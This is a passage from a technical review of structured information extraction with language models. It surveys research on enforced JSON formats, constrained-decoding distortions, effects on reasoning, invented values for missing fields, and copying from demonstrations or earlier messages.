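Format errors have still appeared in practice when JSON was enforced. *LEAF* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used three open models with enforced JSON to extract symptoms from 3,253 Chinese medical records. Between 96% and 100% of the outputs were valid, depending on the model. One model sometimes wrapped its JSON in Markdown code fences, which a JSON grammar should not allow, so the constraint may not have covered the whole output. The schema handled missing information well by requiring the model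 to choose "present", "absent" or "not mentioned" for each of 35 symptoms.

### Valid records with wrong contents

Chavan tested five models on 14 tasks that required structured output, with and without format enforcement. The models had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Without enforcement, four of them each returned valid output for either 11 or 13 tasks, and the fifth did so for all 14. With enforcement, all five returned valid output for every task.

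Enforcing the format also improved the contents, because some errors were only errors of notation. On a receipt, two of the models had written prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks, where the schema asked for a number. With enforcement, they wrote the correct numbers. Average accuracy rose from 0.771 to 0.986 for Llama 3.2 1B, and from 0.871 to 0.943 for the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in code, where a 2-billion-parameter model gained more than a 32-billion-parameter one when the constraint suited the task.

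Enforcement did not help when the model had misunderstood the task. One task called for a web search and an email. Qwen3 0.6B requested only the search, with or without enforcement, and the output was valid because the schema required only one action. Llama 3.2 1B included both and got full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", which satisfied the schema's requirement for text in that field. These examples show that a valid record can be useless, but the percentages are rough because they come from 14 tasks written by one researcher.

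In the clinical study, Wiest and colleagues found more serious errors. They enforced a grammar that made Llama 2 first give an excerpt from the patient's history and then state, as true or false, whether the patient had a certain symptom. This made all the records parseable. But the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, wrote "She had confusion present at admission" for a patient whose history contained nothing about confusion. It also reported ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, in a woman whose history described her as healthy apart from a mass on her kidney. The grammar required an excerpt but could not ensure that the words came from the history.

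With no demonstration in the prompt, only 16% of the 7-billion-parameter model's reports of ascites were correct, compared with 44% for the largest version, which has 70 billion parameters. Only 20 of the 500 patients had ascites, so even a modest rate of false alarms produced more false reports than there were real cases. Some of these errors may have been misreadings rather than fabrications, but all of them were in valid JSON, so enforcing the format would not have prevented them. Enforcing the format would also not stop the model from copying from the prompt. When the researchers put a demonstration inside the instructions, the model answered questions about new patients with details from the demonstration.

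### How blocking tokens can distort the probabilities

Blocking tokens can also change which valid outputs a model is likely to write. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates this with an example adapted from Park and colleagues' 2024 analysis of the problem. A model writes five-digit strings of 0s and 1s, and all 32 strings are equally likely. The grammar allows 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. If the model wrote freely and a program threw away the invalid strings, each of the 17 valid strings would make up 1/17 of those kept.

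Constrained decoding gives a different result because the software checks whether a valid string can still follow, but not how likely the model was to write one. Both digits are valid at the start, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. After a 0, the grammar allows only more zeros, so the output is 00000 half of the time, more than eight times as often as it should be. The other 16 strings each appear 1/32 of the time.

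A correct method would multiply the probability of each digit by the chance that the model, if left alone, would go on to finish a valid string. That chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The corrected probability of starting with 0 is

(1/2 × 1/16) / (1/2 × 1/16 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/17.

Nobody can calculate this chance exactly for real models, because there are too many possible continuations. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes how Park and colleagues approximated it with a sampling method called ASAp.

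Something similar could happen in a date field that accepts only days of the week. Suppose the model is most likely to write "To be confirmed", and the first token of that phrase is just the letter T. The software allows the T because Tuesday and Thursday start with it, and the model then has to write one of those two days. If null is also allowed, a corrected method would shift probability toward null, because the model rarely follows that T with a valid day.

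The earlier example of the missing time, however, has no distortion to correct, because each value is a single token and 0.67 and 0.33 are the model's own probabilities once null is ruled out. Even a perfect sampling method would return the same made-up times, so the only remedy is to change the schema.

A model's tokens often combine letters and punctuation in ways that do not line up with the units of a grammar, and *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) reports that handling this mismatch carelessly can lower accuracy significantly. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a model is about to write 89,000 where the correct form is 89000. The software blocks the comma, and the model, now in the middle of an unfamiliar sequence, writes 890000, so a formatting error becomes a wrong number.

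### Does an enforced format weaken reasoning?

Researchers have argued most about how enforcing a format affects reasoning. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, gave several models math word problems and puzzles about joining the last letters of names and tracking people who swap objects. The models generally scored lower in JSON mode than when they answered in ordinary prose. One clear cause in the letter puzzle was that GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON-mode response, so the reasoning couldn't improve the answer.

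On classification tasks, where the model picks from a list, JSON mode did about as well as prose and sometimes better. On other tasks, format errors may account for some of the losses. When the researchers added a schema to the prompt for the math problems, Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 87% to 23%. But about 60% of its JSON answers to these problems could not be parsed, which may explain much of the drop.

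Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, objected that the comparison was unfair. He works for .txt, which sells structured generation, so he had an interest in the outcome, but he pointed out that one of the JSON prompts for the letter puzzle told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing any fields. He wrote a clearer prompt, put the reasoning field first, and reran the tests on one of the same models. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, repeated Kurt's tests and extended them to GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without enforcement, then with an enforced schema or pattern.

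| Test | Model | Math problems | Last letters | Swapped objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 94.6 / 91.7 | 83.1 / 86.1 | 82.9 / 81.8 |
| Kurt | Llama 3 8B | 77 / 78 | 73 / 77 | 41 / 44 |
| Castillo, no demonstrations | GPT-4o-mini | 94.3 / 93.5 | 87.3 / 87.3 | 95.1 / 89.8 |
| Castillo, three demonstrations | GPT-4o-mini | 93.9 / 93.0 | 92.0 / 93.3 | 92.7 / 65.9 |
| Geng and colleagues, with Guidance | Llama 3.1 8B | 80.1 / 83.8 | 50.7 / 54.0 | 52.6 / 55.9 |

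Most of the differences are small, and they go in both directions. Kurt's letter puzzle had 150 questions, so his four-point gain amounts to six more correct answers, which could easily be chance. The exception is the 27-point loss that Castillo found for GPT-4o-mini on swapped objects with three demonstrations in the prompt. He could not close the gap with better prompts, and it is unclear from his tests why demonstrations made it so much wider. Kurt was right that poor prompts caused much of the original loss, but his results for one model do not hold for all others.

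Later work has not settled the dispute. Chavan cites a 2026 study by Galeone and colleagues in which enforcement lowered math accuracy in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), Anthropic promised a guaranteed structure "without any impact to model performance". Anthropic was describing its own product, and none of the tests in the table included the models covered by this claim.

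One practical approach is to enforce the format only on the final answer. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let the model reason in ordinary text until it writes a trigger token, then switch on the constraint. Documentation from the trial phase of Anthropic's feature describes much the same method, with the grammar applied to the final answer and not to the thinking before it.

All the tests in the table use puzzles and math problems, so they are weak evidence about extraction, where many values can be copied straight from the text. Some slots do need reasoning, such as the date that a reader has to work out from "Thursday" in the airline report. The clinical study is closer to extraction, and the grammar that made Llama 2 give an excerpt before its verdict did not reduce accuracy. Reasoning first also can't make up for a schema that doesn't allow null. A model may correctly conclude that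 an email gives no time for a meeting, but if the time field accepts only times, the record will still contain a time.

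## Why do models invent values that the text does not contain?

A schema that forbids null forces a model to invent a value when the text gives none, but models also invent values when they are allowed to leave a slot empty. One explanation is that they tend to answer even when the right answer is "none". Another is that they fill in facts remembered from training. A third is that instructions, default values and scoring can favor a guess over a blank. The evidence is weakest for the second explanation. Memory helps models read familiar facts, but researchers have rarely shown that it supplies the wrong values.

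### Sentences with nothing to extract

Most words in a text do not belong in any slot, and a model that does not recognize this can do very badly. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor*, had small fine-tuned models label candidate words and phrases, then passed candidates to GPT-4 as multiple-choice questions. The table gives the combined system's F1 when GPT-4 received only the candidates the small models were unsure about, and when it received all of them. In both cases GPT-4 had no demonstrations and chose from the full list of labels.

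| Task | Unsure candidates only | All candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Types of name | 0.624 | 0.125 |
| Relations between two things | 0.738 | 0.599 |
| Types of event | 0.665 | 0.054 |

Ma and colleagues traced the collapse to negative samples, which are candidates whose correct label is "none". The event data had 38 negatives for every positive, so sending every candidate to GPT-4 meant sending it mostly words with nothing to label. At that ratio, a model that finds every event but wrongly labels a tenth of the negatives has a precision of only about 0.21. The ratio was 44 to 1 among the candidates that the small models found easy, but only 1.4 to 1 among the hard ones.

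The researchers attributed the false positives partly to hallucination and gave two examples. In the first, the model was asked what type of name "died" is in a sentence that begins "Flavius Rumoridus (died 5th century AD) was a Roman soldier". It could have answered "none", but it chose "a person" outside a list of professions. The list included soldiers, so this answer would have been wrong even for "Flavius Rumoridus". In the second, the model labeled the word "of" as an organization. In its written reasoning, it correctly called "of" a preposition and concluded that it was not a known entity, but then it gave the letter of the wrong option.

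These examples are weaker evidence than the scores. The model may have confused "died" with the man who died, and its answer about "of" looks like an error in the last step. Both words are in the text, so neither is a fabricated value. Other false positives came from labeling part of a name, such as "Baron" in "Baron Carl Hurleman". The study does show that a model can often fail to answer "none" when it should. In a template, the same failure would fill a slot that should stay empty.

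"None" is a hard answer partly because nothing in the sentence points to it. A model can recognize an event from a single verb, but it has to rule out every label on the list before answering "none". *Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, McNeal and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a drug interaction task. A sentence lists several drugs that inhibit an enzyme, including clarithromycin and nelfinavir, and adds that they "would be expected to behave similarly". It describes no interaction between those two drugs, but GPT-3 reported one. Masking different words showed that the phrase about similar behavior had influenced the answer.

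The label "none" also covers many different situations. *GPT-RE* (2023) points out that two things in a sentence are often related in a way that is not on the list, in which case the correct label is still "none". In its tests, GPT-3 lost more accuracy on a dataset where 90% of the examples had no listed relation than on one where 17% did.

GPT-3 could also make the opposite error. When Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues asked it to list the diseases in a sentence, it found only 35% of them. Up to half of the sentences contained no disease, and some of the demonstrations were empty too. After the researchers removed all the sentences without a disease, GPT-3 found 59%. In a further test, they added a second empty demonstration to a prompt that already had one:

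| Sentence to label | Probability of an empty answer, one empty demonstration | With two |
|---|---|---|
| Contains no disease | 19% | 49% |
| Contains a disease | 16% | 41% |

The extra demonstration made GPT-3 more likely to answer "none" whether or not the sentence contained a disease. The model was poor at recognizing when an empty answer was right, and the mix of demonstrations affected how often it gave one. In the drug task, the researchers had balanced the labeled examples across the types of relation, although most pairs of drugs in the real data had no relation. That may have made GPT-3 more likely to report interactions.

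Giving the model "none" as an ordinary answer can help. *Aligning Instruction Tasks Unlocks Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Relation Extractors* (2023) reports good results from adding "none of the above", written as a full sentence, to a list of multiple-choice answers. But such an option doesn't always prevent errors, since the model that labeled "died" as a person also had one.

Newer models can still extract too much. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 read images of bank checks and returned 304 correct dates and 686 wrong ones. It found 99% of the dates in the gold answers, so nearly all of the wrong dates were extra dates rather than misreadings. Some may have been printed elsewhere on the checks, so these figures do not show how many the model made up.

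### Facts remembered from training

If a company or a football player appeared in a model's training data, the model could fill a slot with a value from that data instead of the input text and return it as if it were extracted. *Beyond Known Facts* (Amalvy and Huang, 2026) tested whether an extraction system does better on facts that may have been in its training data. Each fact had a subject, a relation, an object and a date, such as a player joining a club on a certain day.

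The known facts dated from 2022 and came from YAGO, a public database drawn from Wikidata. To create the unseen facts, the researchers used a program that learns rules from past events and had it forecast 4,209 facts for 2026. These were plausible but invented, so no model could have learned them. In one, a Jacques Jones joins the football club K.V.C. Westerlo on January 11. Llama 3.3 70B then turned both sets of facts into short newspaper-style texts, and the researchers resampled the sets to give them similar mixes of relations and of dates within the year.

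They tested a system called EDC, which uses the small open model Mistral 7B to extract the facts and then GPT-3.5 Turbo to match the relations to a fixed list. They also tested Mistral 7B alone. The table gives the F1 under their strictest comparison rule.

| System | Facts per text | 2022 facts | 2026 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDC | 1 | 0.729 | 0.701 |
| Mistral 7B alone | 1 | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| EDC | 2 to 4 | 0.853 | 0.843 |
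| Mistral 7B alone | 2 to 4 | 0.842 | 0.830 |

Both systems did significantly worse on the unseen facts when each text contained one fact. With several facts per text, the gap shrank to about 0.01 and was no longer statistically significant.

Some of the gap came from the year itself. When Amalvy and Huang changed the dates of the 2022 facts to 2026, the F1 of Mistral 7B alone fell from 0.679 to 0.659. Changing the 2026 facts to 2022 raised it from 0.619 to 0.647. When both sets have the same year, the gap for Mistral 7B is therefore 0.03 to 0.04, roughly half to two thirds of the original. They attribute the rest to the facts being unseen. But they did not match the people and clubs by how well known they were, so rarer names could account for part of the remaining gap.

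The experiment shows that familiarity makes extraction easier for these systems, and that scores on well-known facts may slightly overstate performance on private emails or new documents. The gap in F1 between familiar and unfamiliar facts does not measure fabrication, because any kind of error lowers F1, and a model that does not know a fact may choose the wrong relation or miss a name. The known facts do not help to identify fabrication either, because a value the model remembered would agree with the text and count as correct. The texts were also written to contain every part of each fact, so the model had no missing values to fill in from memory.

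A more direct test is to check whether the wrong answers are remembered facts. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, replaced the names, numbers and dates with fictitious ones, and asked nine models the same questions about both versions. On questions whose answers are stated in the text, GPT-OSS 20B scored 7 percentage points lower on the altered versions, and OLMo-3 7B Think 9 points lower. But when the models got a question about an altered text wrong, they rarely gave the answer from the real article.

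Some questions could not be answered from the article, so the correct response was to refuse. If models answer such questions because of what they remember, they should refuse more often when the names are fictitious. On unanswerable questions that required reasoning, OLMo-3 7B Instruct refused 4 points more often with fictitious names, but the Think version refused 5.5 points less often. On those that required only simple extraction, both models' differences were within the range of chance.

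Developers can test for the effect in their own data by withholding the document from the model. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) reports a test in which six leading models answered questions about a collection of documents without seeing any of it. Any correct answer had to come from memory or luck, and luck alone would get about 3% of the questions right. The same test on a template would show which slots a model can fill without reading the document, but not whether it fills them that way when it has the text.

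### Null or a guess

When a document doesn't contain the value for a field, a model can return either null or a guess, and the output format can determine which. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave 13 models social media posts with counts of likes and replies, but not the replies themselves, and asked how people had reacted. Each model answered once in prose, once in a JSON format that allowed "insufficient evidence" or null in every field, and once in a format that required a value in every field. The table gives, for six of the models, the share of answers that described reactions the model could not have seen.

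| Model | Prose | JSON, blanks allowed | JSON, values required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The last column mostly shows which models followed a schema that did not allow blanks. Haiku reached 0% by breaking the format. The middle column is more informative because models could give a valid and honest answer. GPT-5.5 always did, but Sonnet and all nine of the small open models in the study usually did not. Most of those models also described the unseen reactions in prose, so JSON was not the cause.

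Usman then enforced the schema with constrained decoding on five of the open models, still allowing blanks. In about 200 runs, no model left the overall mood, the main themes or the sample reaction blank. They used "insufficient evidence" 12 times for how controversial the post was. The models may have treated the 12,400 likes as evidence of a positive mood, but this would not explain why they quoted reactions that nobody had written.

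The type of field also matters. In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in a form about a customer's phone call that no one had transcribed. It had to pick the customer's mood from a fixed list and did so in all 20 runs, usually choosing "frustrated" because the ticket had high priority and three earlier contacts. The quotation field accepted any text, and there GPT-5.5 wrote that no quote was available. When the input included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled every field correctly.

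An instruction can reduce guessing if the output format lets the model leave a value out. In an earlier version of Usman's task, telling the models not to infer people's mood cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference for four of the six models tested. In 2023, Ma and colleagues tried five instructions that told the model what to write if it found no names, and found little benefit. ChatGPT's F1 was between 0.568 and 0.583 with them, compared with 0.576 without an instruction. F1 reflects all errors, though, so a small drop in false positives might not show.

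Some developers specify what to write in place of a missing value. The prompt in *Visual Information Extraction from Documents via Classification-Guided Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) prescribes the word "unidentified" and includes demonstrations with missing information. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, a benchmark from Apple for extracting records from images, use default values that depend on the field. If a schema has no default of its own, these are the results for required fields in a meeting record:

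| Required field | SO-Bench default | How a program might read it |
|---|---|---|
| Place, as text | # | No place given |
| Number of guests | 0 | Nobody is coming |
| Online meeting, true or false | false | The meeting is in person |
| Date | 1970-01-01 | The meeting took place in 1970 |
| Morning, afternoon or evening | morning | The meeting is in the morning |

The same prompt includes an instruction never to hallucinate values, and the defaults give models an alternative to guessing. But only the first default is plainly a placeholder. The last default is to take the first option on the list, and a reader of the record cannot tell that option from a value that was in the image. Feng and colleagues used the same rules to make the gold answers, so a model that follows them is marked correct for answering "morning" even if the image gives no time of day.

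Scoring also affects whether a model guesses or leaves a field blank, because developers train and select models for high scores. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank. If a model has a 20% chance of guessing the time of a meeting, a guess scores 0.2 points on average and a blank scores 0. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, and guessing is better than leaving a blank only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

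The researchers did not test this argument about incentives by training models under different scoring rules, but it does fit how models behave. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Models also do not usually label their guesses as guesses. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models answered 471 questions that lacked some necessary context, and only 27 of the answers mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption.

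Extraction benchmarks can have the same flaw. The main SO-Bench scores measure how many of the fields in the gold answer the model got right. As Feng and colleagues acknowledge, inventing a value for an optional field that the gold answer leaves out does not lower these scores. *ExtractBench* (2026) instead counts a value as a hallucination when the gold answer is null, and a missing value as an omission. Training a model on a score that penalizes both errors would reward it for learning when null is correct.

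### False additions and true ones

A value that the document does not mention can still be true. Kalai and colleagues describe two kinds of hallucination, those that contradict the prompt and those that contradict the training data or the outside world. A true but unmentioned value is neither kind, but *ExtractBench* would still count it as an error because the gold answer for that field is null.

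One demonstration in Ma and colleagues' prompts adds correct information that its text does not contain. It asks how the FAA, the American aviation regulator, is related to the U.S. in a sentence about safety ratings. The answer provided is that the agency has its headquarters there, and the explanation adds that they are in Washington, D.C. The sentence does not mention Washington or any headquarters. A model that learned from this demonstration could reasonably put "Washington, D.C." in a slot for the agency's location.

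Outside knowledge can also be legitimate when a model uses it to interpret a value in the text rather than to add one. In another of their examples, a woman disappeared from "Belo Horizonte, Minas Gerais", and the language model corrected a smaller model that had classified Minas Gerais as a city. The correction required knowledge that Minas Gerais is a Brazilian state, but the name itself came from the text.

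A value that a model adds from memory is more likely to be true if the fact is a common one. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further tuning. A model is therefore more likely to be right about the headquarters of a federal agency than about the job title of someone in a private email.

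An invented value can do obvious damage if it is false, such as sending someone to a meeting at the wrong time. Even a true one misrepresents what the source text says. If a medical record does not mention smoking and a model enters "non-smoker", the patient may well not smoke, but a doctor reading the entry would think that someone had asked. Similarly, if a model fills a gap with something it learned from Wikipedia, a researcher could mistake the extracted record for independent confirmation of the Wikipedia article.

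Added values that are true are harder to catch than false ones, because they would pass a fact-check and only a comparison with the document shows that they are unsupported. Filling in missing values from background knowledge can also produce errors, even when the fact is well known. If an Enron email says only that "the CEO" will attend a meeting, a model might fill in Kenneth Lay, who led the company for most of its existence. That would be wrong for an email from the spring of 2001, because Jeffrey Skilling was CEO from February to August of that year.

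## When does a model copy from its examples or from earlier messages?

Some wrong values appear elsewhere in the prompt but not in the text that the model should extract from. Models are most likely to copy from a demonstration that closely resembles the current input, though larger models copy somewhat less. In conversations, models also drop earlier values that they should have kept. Hardly anyone has counted how often copying puts a wrong value into an extracted record, so the rate is unknown.

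### What to copy and what to leave

Copying is hard to suppress because the model is supposed to copy part of each demonstration. In the invented prompt's filled template, "Meeting on Friday at 3:30 in Room 12 to discuss the hiring plan", the model should repeat "Meeting on", "at", "in" and "to discuss" in that order and replace the rest. Nothing in the text marks which words are format and which are content. If the prompt has several demonstrations, the words that stay the same across them show the format, but if every meeting is in Room 12, the room looks like part of the format too.

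In a conversation, whether a model should copy a value from an earlier message depends on what people mean. Suppose an assistant recommends a hotel called Autumn House. If the user replies "Yes please", the name belongs in the booking record, although the user never typed it. If the user asks for somewhere cheaper, the name should be left out. A model can't get both cases right by always ignoring earlier messages or always copying values from them.

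### How a model finds and repeats a pattern

Language models use earlier tokens through attention heads. At each position in the text, a head gives every earlier token a weight and brings in information mainly from the tokens with the highest weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers can work together to repeat a pattern:

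1. The first head adds to each token some information about the token before it. In "Room 12", the position of "12" now also carries the information that "Room" came just before.
2. Later, the model writes "Room" again. The second head, called the induction head, looks for an earlier token that followed "Room" and finds "12".
3. The induction head makes "12" more likely as the next token.

The researchers tested for induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens, which no model could have memorized. The heads therefore apply a general rule (if B followed A before, predict B after A again) that does not depend on familiar phrases.

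The invented prompt shows why this can cause trouble. Suppose the model has written "Meeting on Tuesday at TIME in Room". In the prompt, "Room" comes before "12" twice, both times in the demonstration, and before "5" once, in the current email. A head that matched only the last word would support both numbers, and something else in the model would have to favor the current email. The missing time is a harder case because the word "at" does not occur in the current email. It comes before "3:30" twice in the demonstration and before the placeholder TIME once in the empty template, and the only actual time available to copy is the demonstration's 3:30, which is wrong for the current email.

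Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads can also match similar but not identical things, such as a word and its translation. Such a head could connect one email and its template with another email that shares few of its words, as few-shot prompting requires. The mechanism that lets a model learn from demonstrations may therefore also produce copied values.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and switched off heads more than 50,000 times. They consider the evidence that induction heads help models learn from the prompt strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mostly correlational for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off the induction heads in three models that were learning made-up token sequences from the prompt. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the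 one with 3 billion got much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. Removing all of a model's induction heads is therefore not a sensible way to prevent copying, since the model might no longer learn from its demonstrations.

### A demonstration identical to the test input

*Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) measured copying in an extreme case. The model classified customer reviews as positive or negative, and one of its demonstrations was the same review it had to classify, with either the correct or the wrong label. The table gives the share of answers that matched that demonstration's label.

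| Label on the identical demonstration | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | GPT-NeoX (20 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |

The second row is the better measure of copying, because a model that gives the correct label may have understood the review. With ordinary demonstrations, GPT-J chose the wrong label for about 16% of these reviews. When the prompt included the review with the wrong label, it chose the wrong label 74% of the time.

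The scoring method probably made the effect larger. The researchers compared how probable the review was after each label, rather than having the models write a label. If the prompt already contains the whole review after "terrible", a model can predict the review by copying it word for word, which gives "terrible" a large advantage. The percentages may be lower for a model that writes its own answer.

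A model can copy a demonstration's label even when the demonstration isn't identical to the test input. In one example, the test review says that a music player may be really cool, "but it's not worth the price", and one of the three demonstrations reads, "This player is not worth any price." The model answered "great" when that demonstration was labeled "great", and "terrible" when the researchers changed the label to "terrible". But when demonstrations were chosen at random, it hardly mattered whether their labels were right. GPT-J averaged 67.9% over six datasets with correct labels and 67.4% with random ones.

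Lyu and colleagues wanted to build demonstrations without labeled data by finding sentences similar to the test input and giving them random labels. A model that copied these labels would give random answers, so the researchers made two changes. They replaced each similar sentence with the one next to it in the source text, which tends to have the same subject but different words. They also labeled the demonstrations "good" or "bad" but had the model choose between "great" and "terrible", so it had no exact label to copy. On the customer reviews, GPT-J scored 73% with no demonstrations, 62% with similar sentences and random labels, and 80% with both changes.

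In template filling, too, a demonstration can be nearly identical to the new input. A weekly meeting invitation may differ from last week's only in the date and the room, which the model needs to get right. If a developer uses last week's invitation as a demonstration, the *Z-ICL* results suggest that copying would be most likely here, although Lyu and colleagues tested only classification. Their use of synonyms would not transfer well, because a room number has no synonym.

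### Counting vowels and removing neurons

*Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024) defines a copying error as a wrong answer that matches the answer to one of the demonstrations. Its main example is a vowel-counting task. The prompt contains the demonstrations "New York → 2" and "Lyon → 1", followed by Florida as the query. The correct answer is 3, so 2 or 1 would be a copying error.

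They used this task to look for the neurons responsible, meaning individual units inside the model's layers:

1. They collected prompts on which the model gave a copied answer.
2. For each neuron, they raised its value from zero to its normal level in 20 steps. At each step they calculated how strongly the neuron affected the gap between the probability of the copied answers and that of the correct one.
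3. They averaged the results over many prompts and set the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero, which is called pruning. They tried removing between 1% and 10% of the neurons in a layer and kept whatever worked best on further vowel-counting examples.
4. They tested the pruned model on other tasks, such as forming plurals and naming capitals, without selecting new neurons.

In three simple tasks with three small models, most errors were copying errors, and pruning neurons reduced them. The table gives the accuracy for changing a letter to uppercase. As a control, the researchers removed the same percentage of neurons at random.

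| Model | Demonstrations | Original model | Copying neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 1 | 24% | 51% | 23% |
| GPT-2 Small | 1 | 24% | 53% | 34% |
| Bloom-560M | 1 | 76% | 81% | 76% |
| OPT-350M | 4 | 92% | 97% | 92% |
| GPT-2 Small | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bloom-560M | 4 | 96% | 98% | 95% |

The gains were largest with one demonstration, when a model has the least information for separating format from content. With four demonstrations, the original models already made few errors. Neurons chosen for their effect on vowel counting also mattered for uppercase letters, which suggests that some of the copying does not depend on the task.

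This definition can count a wrong answer as copied when it matches a demonstration only by chance. Most words have only a few vowels, so a model that miscounts them will often give a number that is already in the prompt. In a two-label task with both labels among the demonstrations, every wrong answer would count as copied. In templates, copying is the obvious explanation when a record wrongly contains "Ernesto" and a demonstration contains the same name. A match on "Tuesday" is weak evidence of copying, because there are only seven days.

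### Later work on larger models

A model can copy a word from its prompt even when no pattern repeats. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that almost any word in the prompt becomes more likely to appear in the answer, an effect they call contextual entrainment. They put a short context before a question and measured the probability of a word from that context as the next token. Putting only the random word "Promotion" before a question about the color of a mango made "Promotion" a more likely answer. An induction head would not explain this, because the model isn't completing an earlier phrase. The effect appeared in GPT-2 XL and all four Llama models they tested, and it was stronger when the context was false.

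The increase is large in relative terms but often too small to change the answer. Words from the context typically had a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001 without it, and the context could raise this by a factor of 10 to 100. In questions about capital cities, the wrong city from the context rose on average from about 1,757th to 38th place among the possible next tokens, but the correct answer stayed first. Llama 3.1 8B is good at recalling capitals, however, so the correct answer was a strong alternative. When the text has no value for a slot, the only alternative is a placeholder, which is weaker, so the same increase might matter more. Niu and colleagues did not test this.

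In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) extended the work to whole sentences and 26 models, and let some models answer freely. In one test, the prompt contained a true but unhelpful statement, such as "Paris is part of France", followed by a question such as "Which country is Tokyo in?" The table compares base models, which have only learned to continue text, with their instruction-tuned versions.

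| Model | Version | Correct without the statement | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Base | 57.0% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 79.4% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | 79.2% | 73.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 67.4% | 54.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 81.4% |

The base models lost 32 percentage points on average, while the tuned models lost only 4. Some of the loss may not come from copying, since the scoring only checked whether the correct answer appeared in the output. But the difference is a reason not to apply results from GPT-J or OPT directly to the chat models that developers now use for extraction.

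Increasing a model's size reduces copying less than tuning does. Putting an opinion statement in the prompt made each of the statement's tokens about 50 times as likely on average in the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and about 29 times as likely in the version with 32 billion. The statement also raised the probability of different sentences on related topics, and this effect was stronger in larger models.

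*Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (2026) reports a similar effect in commercial models. Five demonstrations containing numbers with strong cultural associations shifted the later output of Anthropic's mid-sized and large models, while the small Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost unaffected. Both the presence of demonstrations and their content contributed to the shift. A search for copied names would not detect this kind of influence.

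A model that follows the required format has not necessarily used its demonstrations well. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, describes models that classify images less accurately as demonstrations are added, but still return valid labels. The study does not show that the wrong labels were copied from the demonstrations.

Researchers have also tried switching off the attention heads behind contextual entrainment. For capital cities, Niu and colleagues found 36 such heads among the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B. With those heads off, the wrong city fell back to about 1,290th place in the model's ranking, and the model did nearly as well as before on other tasks. Their heads differed for each kind of fact, but Liu and Chu identified a shared set, 2% to 4% of all heads, and switching it off roughly halved the effect for every kind. *From Relation-Specific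 Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports evidence for a mixture of shared and specific heads. Switching off the shared heads raised accuracy only modestly in Liu and Chu's test with an unhelpful statement, from 60.7% to 64.5%. Developers who use a model through a company's interface can't switch off its heads or prune its neurons.

### Values from earlier in a conversation

A booking assistant keeps a record of what the user wants so far, called the dialogue state, and updates it after every message. *ChatGPT for Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking* (Heck, Lubis and colleagues, 2023) tested the January 9, 2023 version of ChatGPT on this task, using 1,000 conversations about hotels, trains, restaurants and similar bookings. ChatGPT received instructions once, at the start of each chat, with no demonstrations. After each exchange, it was supposed to return only the changes to the dialogue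 state.

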